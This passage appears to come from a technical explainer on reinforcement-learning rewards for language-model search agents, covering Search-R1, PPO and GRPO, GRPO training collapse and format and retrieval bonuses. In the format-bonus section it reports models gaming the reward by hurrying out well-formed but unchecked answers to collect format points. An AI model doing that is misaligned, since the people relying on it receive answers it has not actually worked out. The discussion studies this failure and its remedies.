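# Rewards and context length in reinforcement learning for language-model agents that search and use tools

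## How a search agent is trained: episodes, rewards and updates

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results and search again before it answers a question. Since early 2025, the usual way to train one has been reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a short program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The score usually comes once, at the end, after several searches and up to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A single score gives little information about each step, so much of the later research tries either to extract more information from it or to add other scores.

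Earlier developers either wrote prompts that told the model when and how to search or fine-tuned it to imitate recorded examples of good searching (Lin, Wu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, 2025). Others trained the model on preferences between pairs of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method because a preference for one text over another cannot be used to trace a wrong answer back to an early search.

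### One episode from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that much later work copies. The paper includes a complete episode (one attempt at a question, also called a rollout) from its trained model. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question because the second search needs the singer's name, which only appears in the results of the first.

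The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer between three different pairs of tags. The model first writes that it needs to find the singer's birthplace, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". Generation stops at the closing search tag. The surrounding program extracts the query, sends it to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text. One of them mentions Britney Spears. The model then resumes generating and searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", which returns a passage containing the answer, McComb, Mississippi.

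The model could stop there, but it runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as self-verification, but it could equally be unnecessary. The reward doesn't help us tell which, because the episode would have earned the same score without the search. For comparison, they trained a model with the same kind of reward but no search engine. It guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

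A turn is one pass through this loop, in which the model writes, calls the search engine or answers, and gets any result back. Jin and colleagues allow four actions per episode, so three searches and an answer used all four. A turn with neither a query nor an answer also counts, and the program responds with a fixed message that the action was incorrect. The full text may not exceed 4,096 tokens, which is enough for short questions like this one but not for long web research. There, an episode can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Training normally leaves the pasted passages out of the update because the model did not write them. This is called loss masking.

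### Scoring the answer

The program that scores the episode grades only the final answer, by comparing it with the gold answer, the reference answer stored with the question. This kind of reward is called an outcome reward. A process reward instead scores intermediate steps, for instance whether a search returned a passage that the answer depends on. Li and colleagues point out that outcome rewards need no expert demonstrations, just questions, gold answers and a reliable way to compare two answers. A process reward also needs a way to judge whether a step is good.

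The two standard ways to compare answers come from *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals a gold answer after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. Hugging Face's *compute score*, a copy of the dataset's official scoring script, normalises text by converting it to lower case, deleting punctuation, deleting the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing extra spaces. "The Beatles." therefore matches "beatles", but "McComb, MS" does not match "McComb, Mississippi" because the script doesn't expand abbreviations.

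Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (The "tokens" here are whole words, split at spaces after normalisation.) Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

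Suppose the gold answer is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie". EM is 0. Precision is 1 because the model's only word is correct, and recall is 0.5 because the model gave one of the two gold words. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. When a question has several gold answers, EM and F1 are each computed against every answer, and the highest score is used.

F1 gives partial credit to some wrong answers, such as 0.5 for "Pierre Curie" when the reference answer is "Marie Curie". EM gives 0 to some correct answers, such as "Marie Skłodowska Curie" for the same question. In *SQuAD* (2016), people's answers scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1 when compared with other people's answers, and the mismatches arose mostly because one person had included a phrase that another left out. A model trained with EM as its reward will therefore sometimes get a 0 for an answer that any reader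 would accept.

### From a score to an update

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. In reinforcement learning the model in this role is the policy. After an episode, one can compute for each token the model wrote the small change to its weights that would make that token more likely in the same place. The policy gradient adds these changes up, each multiplied by a number for how well things went:

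$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi$ is the probability the model gave it, and $A_t$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, describes supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, as the same formula with $A_t$ fixed at 1 and someone else's text in place of the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning therefore makes every token in the example more likely and never makes a token less likely for having led to a wrong answer.

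The advantage is the reward measured relative to a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally get on that question. Without a baseline, training would reinforce a correct answer to a question the model always gets right as strongly as a first success on a difficult one. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate this baseline.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to forecast the final reward from any point in the episode. With the settings of Jin and colleagues, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the forecast at that token, leaving aside a penalty described below. In the fragrance episode, a good value model would forecast a low reward at the start and a reward close to 1 after the passage about McComb arrived. The first two searches would then get a large share of the credit and the redundant third almost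 none. Real value models may not forecast that well, but PPO can at least assign different credit to different searches.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. It runs a group of $G$ episodes on the same question and compares them with each other. If the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of an episode $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

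$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

and with an outcome reward every token that the model wrote in the episode gets this same number, the redundant search included. In exchange, as Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, note, dropping a network about as large as the policy roughly halves the memory and computing needed for training.

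Five episodes with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have a mean reward of 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.4, since the squared deviations (four of 0.04 and one of 0.64) average 0.16. The successful episode gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2.0, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The advantages always sum to zero. The rarer result always gets the advantage of larger magnitude, so with four successes and one failure, each success would get 0.5 and the failure would get −2.0.

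Both algorithms also limit how far the policy can move. They compare a token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated the episode. Once the ratio of the two leaves a set band, 0.8 to 1.2 for Jin and colleagues, they stop encouraging further change in the same direction. They also apply a small penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift.

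GRPO can also use process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version in which a trained model scores each reasoning step and the algorithm normalises those scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. This version beat the outcome-only version on two mathematics benchmarks, but the steps were lines of a solution, and the model did not use a search engine between them.

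### When every episode in a group scores the same

In GRPO, a group's rewards contribute nothing to the update if they are all equal, and this weakness matters a good deal for search. If all five episodes fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage formula becomes 0/0, and implementations set the advantages to 0. The same happens if all five succeed. Such a group still takes as much compute to generate as any other.

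How often this happens with a binary reward is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the chance that the current policy answers a given question correctly, and let the $G$ episodes be independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two cases exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard question with $p = 0.05$ and groups of five, this is about 0.77, so more than three groups in four are wasted. With groups of 16, it falls to 0.44. At $p = 0.5$ with groups of five, it is only 0.06. The formula is symmetric, so a question the model gets right 95% of the time wastes the same share of groups as one it gets wrong 95% of the time.

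Larger groups are more likely to have mixed rewards, but they use more episodes. Eighty episodes on questions with $p = 0.05$ can make 16 groups of five, of which about 3.6 will have mixed rewards, or five groups of 16, of which about 2.8 will, so the small groups do slightly better per episode. Experiments comparing group sizes have had conflicting results. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained a small search agent and got the same final accuracy from groups of four as from groups of eight, with half as many episodes. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a model on school mathematics. Its accuracy started at 25.5% and after 200 training steps was 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight.

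Real training runs also produce a larger share of uniform groups than the average success rate suggests. Nie and colleagues prove that this happens because the curve $p^G + (1-p)^G$ bends upwards, so a mixture of very easy and very hard questions produces more uniform groups than a set of medium ones with the same average success rate. Their untrained model solved about a quarter of the problems, which predicts that 32% of groups of four would be uniform. In one logged run, 69% were, mostly because every attempt in the group failed. Training on search shows the same pattern. Late in training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model of Coelho and colleagues always answered about 35% of the sampled questions correctly, and it always got an even larger share wrong.

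One response is to filter out uniform groups. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards them and keeps drawing new questions until the batch is full. Coelho and colleagues object that the model may be able to answer a question a hundred updates later even if it can't now, so they return such questions to the pool. For the same number of episodes, this raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 64.9% to 66.0% with the smaller of their two models and from 68.7% to 71.3% with the larger. Nie and colleagues instead change the baseline so that a correct answer always gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, regardless of the other results in the group. This raised their score from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four, but by only about four points with groups of eight.

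The remaining option is to change the reward so that ties become rare, and this is where partial credit comes in. Suppose five episodes on the "Marie Curie" question all end in answers that EM rejects:

| Final answer | EM | Advantage under EM | Token F1 | Advantage under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.49 |
| Pierre Curie | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.92 |
| Albert Einstein | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
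| Ernest Rutherford | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

The group is useless for training under EM, but F1 ranks its episodes clearly. The update then favours the episodes that came close to the correct answer, and also the one that gave Marie Curie's husband as its answer.

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the size of the partial credit hardly matters when the episodes would otherwise tie. If four episodes score 0 and the fifth scores 0.1 for using the tags correctly, the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the advantages are 2.0 and −0.5, the same as if the fifth had answered correctly. A small bonus has a small effect only when some episode in the group earns a large reward.

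He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, ran into the tie problem when they trained a model to answer questions from stored notes on past conversations. They used groups of four answers, the most that fitted on their single graphics card. An EM reward produced no learning signal, since none of the four answers was likely to match the gold wording. Switching to token F1, plus a small bonus for format, provided a learning signal. Breaking ties does not guarantee that the model learns much, however. On one of their two test sets, the best training mix raised F1 only from 0.119 to 0.131.

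### The usual questions and the usual corpus

Most experiments on search agents draw on the same seven question sets:

| Test set | Facts to link | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 1 | real queries that people typed into Google |
| TriviaQA | 1 | trivia questions by quiz enthusiasts |
| PopQA | 1 | templates filled with famous and obscure names |
| HotpotQA | 2 | crowdworkers who wrote questions across two Wikipedia articles |
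| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 to 4 | templates and rules applied to Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | single-fact questions chained so that each needs the one before |
| Bamboogle | 2 | handwritten questions that a search engine had answered wrongly |

Jin and colleagues train on NQ and HotpotQA together and test on all seven question sets, so the other five show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of questions. Jayadas and colleagues train on MuSiQue alone. Papers tend to report the plain average of the seven scores, which gives each set equal weight regardless of its size. In the version of the suite that Jayadas and colleagues use, Bamboogle contributes only 125 of the 51,713 questions. One more correct answer on Bamboogle raises that set's score by 0.8 points and the seven-set average by about 0.1, so a gap of a few points on Bamboogle alone means little.

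The search engine in these experiments is usually a program that retrieves passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An encoder model named E5 turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and the program returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, three for Jin and colleagues and five for Jayadas and colleagues. A frozen corpus costs nothing per query and returns the same passages every time, so two training runs can differ in their reward alone. The agent also avoids the advertising, contradictions and dead links of the open web. Some groups test on live search instead and use a second language model to judge whether an answer is correct; Coelho and colleagues do both. A judge model accepts wordings that EM rejects, and a live engine finds pages that a 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks, so these groups' percentages are not directly comparable with EM scores from the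 frozen corpus.

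## Search-R1: reward only for an exactly matching answer

Jin and colleagues posted *Search-R1* in March 2025, two months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned long chains of reasoning from simple automatic checks of its answers. They wanted to know whether the same training would work if the model could stop partway and call a search engine. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a very similar method based on GRPO. Neither method gives the model recorded reasoning to imitate. Later researchers reused Search-R1's settings and ran into the same serious training problem.

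### The rollout loop

In the fragrance episode, the loop runs normally, with the program adding passages after each query until the model answers. The prompt includes permission to search any number of times, but no advice on how to break up a question or when to check a result. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the program appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues from there.

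Despite the promise in the prompt, an episode with no answer after the four allowed actions scores 0. The appendix also limits the model's writing to 500 tokens per turn and each set of passages to 500. Three searches and an answer therefore use at most 3,500 tokens, which leaves about 600 for the prompt within the overall limit of 4,096.

### The objective and the reward

Reinforcement learning for a language model normally maximises the expected reward of text that the model wrote alone. In Search-R1 some of the text comes from a search engine, so Jin and colleagues define the objective over episodes that the policy $\pi$ and the search engine produce together:

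$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a training question, $y$ is the whole episode with its passages, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, is only 0.001. The reward is

$$r(x, y) = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

where $a_{\text{pred}}$ is whatever the model put between the answer tags. Neither formula depends on how many searches the model ran or what they returned.

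The developers of DeepSeek-R1 had added a format reward. Jin and colleagues left it out because their model already kept to the required structure, though they tested format rewards in a follow-up study. The EM reward encourages the format indirectly, since a correct answer outside the tags scores 0. Jin and colleagues also decided against a learned reward model, a second network that would grade the episodes. Their reasons were that large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact form of the reward, and that another network adds computation and complexity. Comparing two short strings takes little computation and gives the policy little to exploit.

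### Results on the seven question sets

Jin and colleagues trained models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models by Alibaba. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. The main runs used PPO for 500 steps with batches of 512, so each model went through about 256,000 episodes. The average EM scores on the seven test sets were:

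| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training and no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| One retrieval before answering | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.265 | 0.348 | not tested |
| Search-R1 (base) | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The most informative baseline is rejection sampling, in which the model attempts each question several times and then learns to imitate its successful attempts. It uses the same correctness signal as Search-R1 but discards the failures. At 7B, it closes only about a third of the gap between ordinary retrieval and Search-R1, so either learning from failures or repeatedly sampling from an improving model must contribute substantially to Search-R1's advantage.

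The averages don't show that the smallest base model, at 3B, gained almost nothing from search on two multi-hop sets it hadn't trained on. It scored 0.273 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.049 on MuSiQue, while the same model trained without a search engine scored 0.268 and 0.055. The 7B base model did much better, with 0.382 and 0.196. On the single-fact sets, the 3B model clearly gained from search, averaging 0.476 against 0.426 for one retrieval. An EM reward can therefore teach a model to chain searches, but it did not reliably do so at 3B.

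Different versions of the paper report different gains. The first reports gains of 26% for the 7B model and 21% for the 3B model over a baseline that retrieves once, based on scores of 0.384 and 0.327. The abstract of a later version reports 41% and 20%. The 41% matches the increase from 0.304, the score with one retrieval, to 0.431. The gain is 24% over rejection sampling, a stronger baseline that the first version lacked.

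### Masking, length and the number of searches

Loss masking made a large difference. To apply it, Jin and colleagues give every token an indicator $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. The PPO objective then averages over the model's own tokens only:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

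where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The passages still influence what the model writes next, because they remain in its context. Without the mask, a correct answer would also train the model to recite the passages it had just read, and a wrong answer would train it to find them less likely. Neither has anything to do with searching well, and a set of passages can easily be longer than the model's own text.

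The 7B base model averaged 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it. The 3B base model scored 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without it. In the first version of the paper, masking had a larger effect on a 3B base model from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, which scored 0.305 with masking and 0.147 without it.

In a training run with the Llama model on Natural Questions, episode length fell sharply over the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler words, while the reward barely rose. Between steps 100 and 130, length and reward both increased quickly. The model had started to call the search engine, and the retrieved passages count towards the length, which then settled at about 500 tokens. A later version of the paper also reports that the number of valid searches per episode grew during training of the 7B base model, which learned to search more often only because doing so led to more correct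 answers.

More retrieved text did not always help. The 7B base model averaged 0.375 with one passage per search, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. With five passages, the reward rose fastest at first but later declined and became unstable. Jin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant passages taught the model to rely less on what it retrieved.

### The collapse under GRPO

Jin and colleagues also trained their models with GRPO. The models learned faster than with PPO, whose value model needs time before its predictions are useful. But in the first version of the paper, the reward collapsed under GRPO for a Llama instruct model, and in later, longer runs it collapsed for Qwen models too, while PPO remained stable.

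Search-R1 saved each model every 100 steps and, if a run failed, went back to the last stable copy. GRPO's published scores therefore come from before the collapse. They are about 0.01 higher than PPO's on three of the four smaller Qwen models. On the fourth, the 7B base model, GRPO scored 0.350 and PPO scored 0.431.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, repeated the GRPO runs on the four models, and all of them collapsed within 300 steps. Their explanation starts from something that should not happen: training lowered the probability of correct episodes. They measured this for each turn $y_t$ of a correct episode as the change in its log-likelihood over an update,

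$$\Delta_t = \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{context})$$

A correct episode has a positive advantage, so $\Delta_t$ should be clearly positive. When it is close to zero or negative, this is called lazy likelihood displacement.

In one of their examples, the question is who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, Australia's rugby league competition. In one episode, the model searches for "NRL grand final 2015 winner" and answers "North Queensland Cowboys". In another, it searches for "who won nrl grand final 2015", gets nearly the same passages and answers "North Queensland". EM scores the first answer 1 and the second 0. GRPO assigns one advantage to all of an episode's tokens, so the update makes the good query in the second episode less likely. The model processes the two queries similarly, so the update also lowers the probability of the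 query in the correct episode.

The less probable a penalised token was, the more the update lowers its score. At the output layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. This factor is 0.1 for a token with $p = 0.9$ and 0.9 for one with $p = 0.1$. Improbable wrong episodes therefore have a disproportionate effect. Deng and colleagues prove that correct episodes can lose probability when the wrong ones are both improbable and similar to them. Once that happens, the model assigns lower probabilities to everything it writes, so later episodes contain more improbable tokens and the next update is larger.

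Search training tends to produce both conditions. Deng and colleagues counted the first search of a wrong episode as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct episode. For a 3B instruct model, the share of wrong episodes with a correct first search was low at first but reached about 60% by step 140, so as the model got better at searching, GRPO penalized good searches more often. Retrieved passages also differ from the model's own prose, and the model's next words became less probable as more of these passages entered the context.

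The collapse was gradual. For a while the reward rose but the likelihood of correct episodes stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120 the likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising. Then the likelihood dropped steeply, the gradients exploded and the run failed. A developer who watched only the reward would have had little warning. The model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose sharply before the run failed. Episode length and the number of searches hardly changed, so longer episodes are unlikely to have caused the collapse.

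Deng and colleagues tested the effect of a single update. For each question with both correct and wrong episodes, they applied one GRPO step to a fresh copy of the model and measured how the likelihood of the correct episodes changed. Between steps 120 and 140 of training, the correct episodes became less likely for more than half of these questions.

### Protecting the likelihood of good episodes

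Their remedy adds a penalty to the GRPO loss. It applies to episodes whose advantage is zero or positive. For each turn, it checks whether the turn as a whole has become less likely, and if so it penalises the tokens responsible:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{\text{turns}} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_k d_k > 0\right] \sum_k \max(0, d_k), \qquad d_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_k)$$

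Here $k$ runs over the tokens of a turn and $N$ is the total number of tokens in these episodes. The reward is still EM alone. The average scores, next to those of Jin and colleagues, were:

| Model | PPO | GRPO before collapse | GRPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.440 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.483 |

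The 7B models now matched the best score Jin and colleagues got with a 14B model. The 3B base model trained stably with the ordinary penalty, but it still ran only one search per question and averaged 0.360. Deng and colleagues then relaxed the penalty on the answer tokens, which made it easier for the model to move away from answering early. The number of searches rose above two per question, and the average score rose to 0.440.

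Some of the gain comes from longer training, since the plain GRPO scores are from checkpoints saved before the collapse. But the penalty also seems to act on the cause of the collapse. In one series of runs, training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a weak one ($\lambda = 0.01$), but was still stable at step 500 with $\lambda = 0.2$. The scores with the penalty are also higher than those of several methods that add rewards for individual turns, the best of which averaged 0.439 at 7B. Unstable training can therefore make an EM reward look less adequate than it is.

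### Reducing the blame for good searches

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, changed the advantages themselves. They trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with token F1 as the reward, given only if the format was right. Plain GRPO still collapsed, at step 58 of 205 for the 7B model, even though this reward gives partial credit for overlapping words. The rugby example suggests why. "North Queensland" gets an F1 of 0.8, but if a group contains only this answer and the full name, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

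To find out how often GRPO penalises good steps, Wu and colleagues collected all the documents that correct episodes had retrieved for a question. They counted a search in a failed episode as probably correct if everything it returned was in this collection. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps of the 7B model were probably correct, and the share was higher in early turns. Human annotators checked 100 searches that met the criterion and found 89% of them helpful. The criterion also excludes some useful searches. When two of the three documents a search returned were in the collection, DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a judge model, rated 59% of such searches helpful.

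Wu and colleagues also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the episodes in a group, but an update adds up contributions from tokens, so the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones if the wrong episodes are longer than the right ones. They suspect that the model gradually moves away from well-formed sentences that happened to end in wrong answers, with too few positive examples to counteract this. In the collapsed runs, the text first turned into a mixture of letters and stray symbols, and then into endless repetition of the tag that opens the model's reasoning.

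Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

- It multiplies the negative advantage of each search step by $1 - c$, where $c$ is the share of retrieved documents that correct episodes also found. A search that returned only such documents gets no penalty. A filter sets $c$ to 0 for near-repeats of earlier searches, so that the model can't escape blame by searching for the same thing again.
- In the final answer turn, it scales up the positive advantages until their total matches that of the negative ones.
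- It puts the opening reasoning tag into the prompt. Every episode starts its turns with this tag, so right and wrong episodes had been pulling its probability in opposite directions.

Adding these to the 7B model one at a time shows how much each contributes. Plain GRPO averaged an F1 of 49.15 just before its collapse. Moving the tag into the prompt alone let the run finish with a score of 52.63, though about 7% of the outputs were close to gibberish. Softer penalties for good searches raised the score to 56.25, and rebalancing the final turn raised it to 56.70 and eliminated the gibberish. Wu and colleagues also tried halving every negative advantage on the search steps, whether or not the search was good. This scored 55.1, 1.6 points lower than the full method, which softens penalties only for good searches. The collection of documents exists only if some episode in the group succeeds,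 and in a quarter or more of the groups none did.

In the same set-up, Deng and colleagues' penalty also prevented collapse at 7B but scored lower, at 54.70. On Qwen's 3B model it produced nothing usable, which Wu and colleagues attribute to too little freedom to explore. Deng and colleagues got good results with 3B models, but they used a different reward and different training questions, and their base model needed the relaxed version.

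Neither account fully explains why PPO did not collapse. Deng and colleagues criticise earlier explanations for leaving this open, including the one that blames small numerical differences between the software that generates episodes and the software that trains on them. But PPO also penalises good searches in failed episodes, because the final reward falls short of the value model's forecast and a good first search therefore gets a negative advantage. Neither group repeated its measurements on a PPO run, which would be the obvious way to find the difference.

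An experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the view that negative advantages are the problem. They trained the 7B base model with GRPO in groups of one, three and five episodes, and it averaged 0.410, 0.363 and 0.350 respectively. A group of one has no other episodes to compare with, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. If the advantage is then the raw reward, as in the textbook version, a wrong answer counts as 0 and the update never pushes an episode's probability down. But removing negative advantages probably has a drawback. When Wu and colleagues scaled the positive advantages beyond the point where they balanced the negative ones, training was stable but the model explored less and its reward levelled off at a lower value.

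## Bonuses for correct format and for finding the evidence

Two months after Search-R1, its developers tested whether the exact-match reward could use some help. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, kept the training questions and the corpus but added a bonus for correct format and another for retrieving text that contains the gold answer. The constants $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the sizes of the two bonuses:

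| Final answer | Format | Gold answer in retrieved text | Reward | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | yes or no | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| correct | faulty | yes or no | $1-\lambda_f$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| wrong | correct | yes | $\lambda_f+\lambda_r$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| wrong | correct | no | $\lambda_f$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| wrong | faulty | yes or no | $0$ | 0 | 0 |

A short program checks the format by reading the tags in order. Reasoning must come before every search and before the answer, results must come after every search, and the episode must end with an answer. The program doesn't require a search, so a line of reasoning followed by a guess earns $\lambda_f$.

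### The format bonus

Jin and colleagues first tested the format bonus alone. The average EM scores on the seven test sets were:

| Model | PPO, EM only | PPO with format bonus | GRPO, EM only | GRPO with format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
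| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

They conclude that the bonus consistently helps, but it lowered the average in four of the twelve settings, three of them with instruct models. The 3B base model improved most clearly, mainly on multi-hop questions. With PPO, its score rose from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue and from 0.273 to 0.387 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on Natural Questions. Under the EM reward, the same model had gained almost nothing from search on these two multi-hop sets, so its small size was not the main obstacle.

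Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the base models' weak instruction-following. A query outside the search tags never reaches the search engine, and the EM reward favours correct tags only when the answer is also right, which is rare for a weak model. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiments, 7B models trained with EM alone kept to the format 90% of the time under PPO and 53% under GRPO. The format bonus had many more format errors to correct under GRPO, where it added 0.070 to the 7B base model's score, than under PPO, where it added 0.003.

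Their figures for untrained models fit less well. The instruct model passed the format check in 12% of episodes and the base model in 10%, yet the instruct model answered 32% of the questions correctly and the base model only 17%. The instruct model probably made working search calls in episodes that failed the check for other reasons.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for long reasoning, did worse than an ordinary base model. It rarely called the search engine early in training, and it ended at 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO. Jin and colleagues again blame poor instruction-following. *SSRL* (2025) reports that a format reward helped both base and instruct models, and that responses grew much longer without it. In that method the model acts as its own search engine by writing the search results itself, so it has more structure to maintain.

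Jin and colleagues tested format bonuses $\lambda_f$ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with PPO. Larger bonuses made training converge faster but could lower the final score. The reward table shows why the score can fall. At 0.6, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.6, more than the 0.4 for a correct answer in a faulty format. At 0.8, a model that always guesses in the correct format gets most of the available reward. Under GRPO, the bonus matters less once the model has learned the format, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

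Even a moderate format bonus can cause problems in long searches. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports that models learned to rush out an answer before the context window ran out, whether or not it was right, because any well-formed answer earned format points. The developers changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0.8 for a correct answer in a faulty format and 0 for any wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same remedy, which amounts to multiplying the format score by correctness instead of adding the two.

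This remedy suits a model that already knows the format. QuarkMedSearch started from an existing search agent, which its developers fine-tuned on recorded searches before reinforcement learning. A base model that gets the format right one time in ten would lose the signal that helped in the 2025 experiments, since all its wrong answers would again score 0. *CAS* (2026), a more recent search agent, still gives a wrong answer 0.2 if the format is correct, and 0.1 if only the answer tags are right.

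### The retrieval bonus

A response earns the second bonus if the gold answer appears as a string anywhere in the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues added this bonus to the format reward, with $\lambda_r = 0.1$, and trained the two smaller base models (3B and 7B) again. The 3B model's average with PPO fell from 0.389 to 0.340, with a lower score on every test set. The averages in the other three settings changed little: from 0.382 to 0.385 for 3B with GRPO, from 0.434 to 0.419 for 7B with PPO, and from 0.420 to 0.410 for 7B with GRPO. The large drop may be partly due to chance, since Wei and colleagues saw large differences between runs when they repeated PPO training five times with a similar merged reward.

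Jin and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. A search that finds the right passage usually leads to a correct answer, so the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward. A bonus for matching a string may also keep the model from learning the search strategy it would otherwise learn.

They also report that larger values of $\lambda_r$ lowered the score further, but this is weak evidence against retrieval rewards in general. At the largest value they tried, 0.5, a 7B model would earn 0.9 for a wrong answer after a successful search, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The bonus also goes only to wrong answers, so a correct answer from memory earns as much as one based on a retrieved passage. And because the bonus is part of the final score, GRPO rewards the wrong answer for the good search before it.

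### Better and worse search engines

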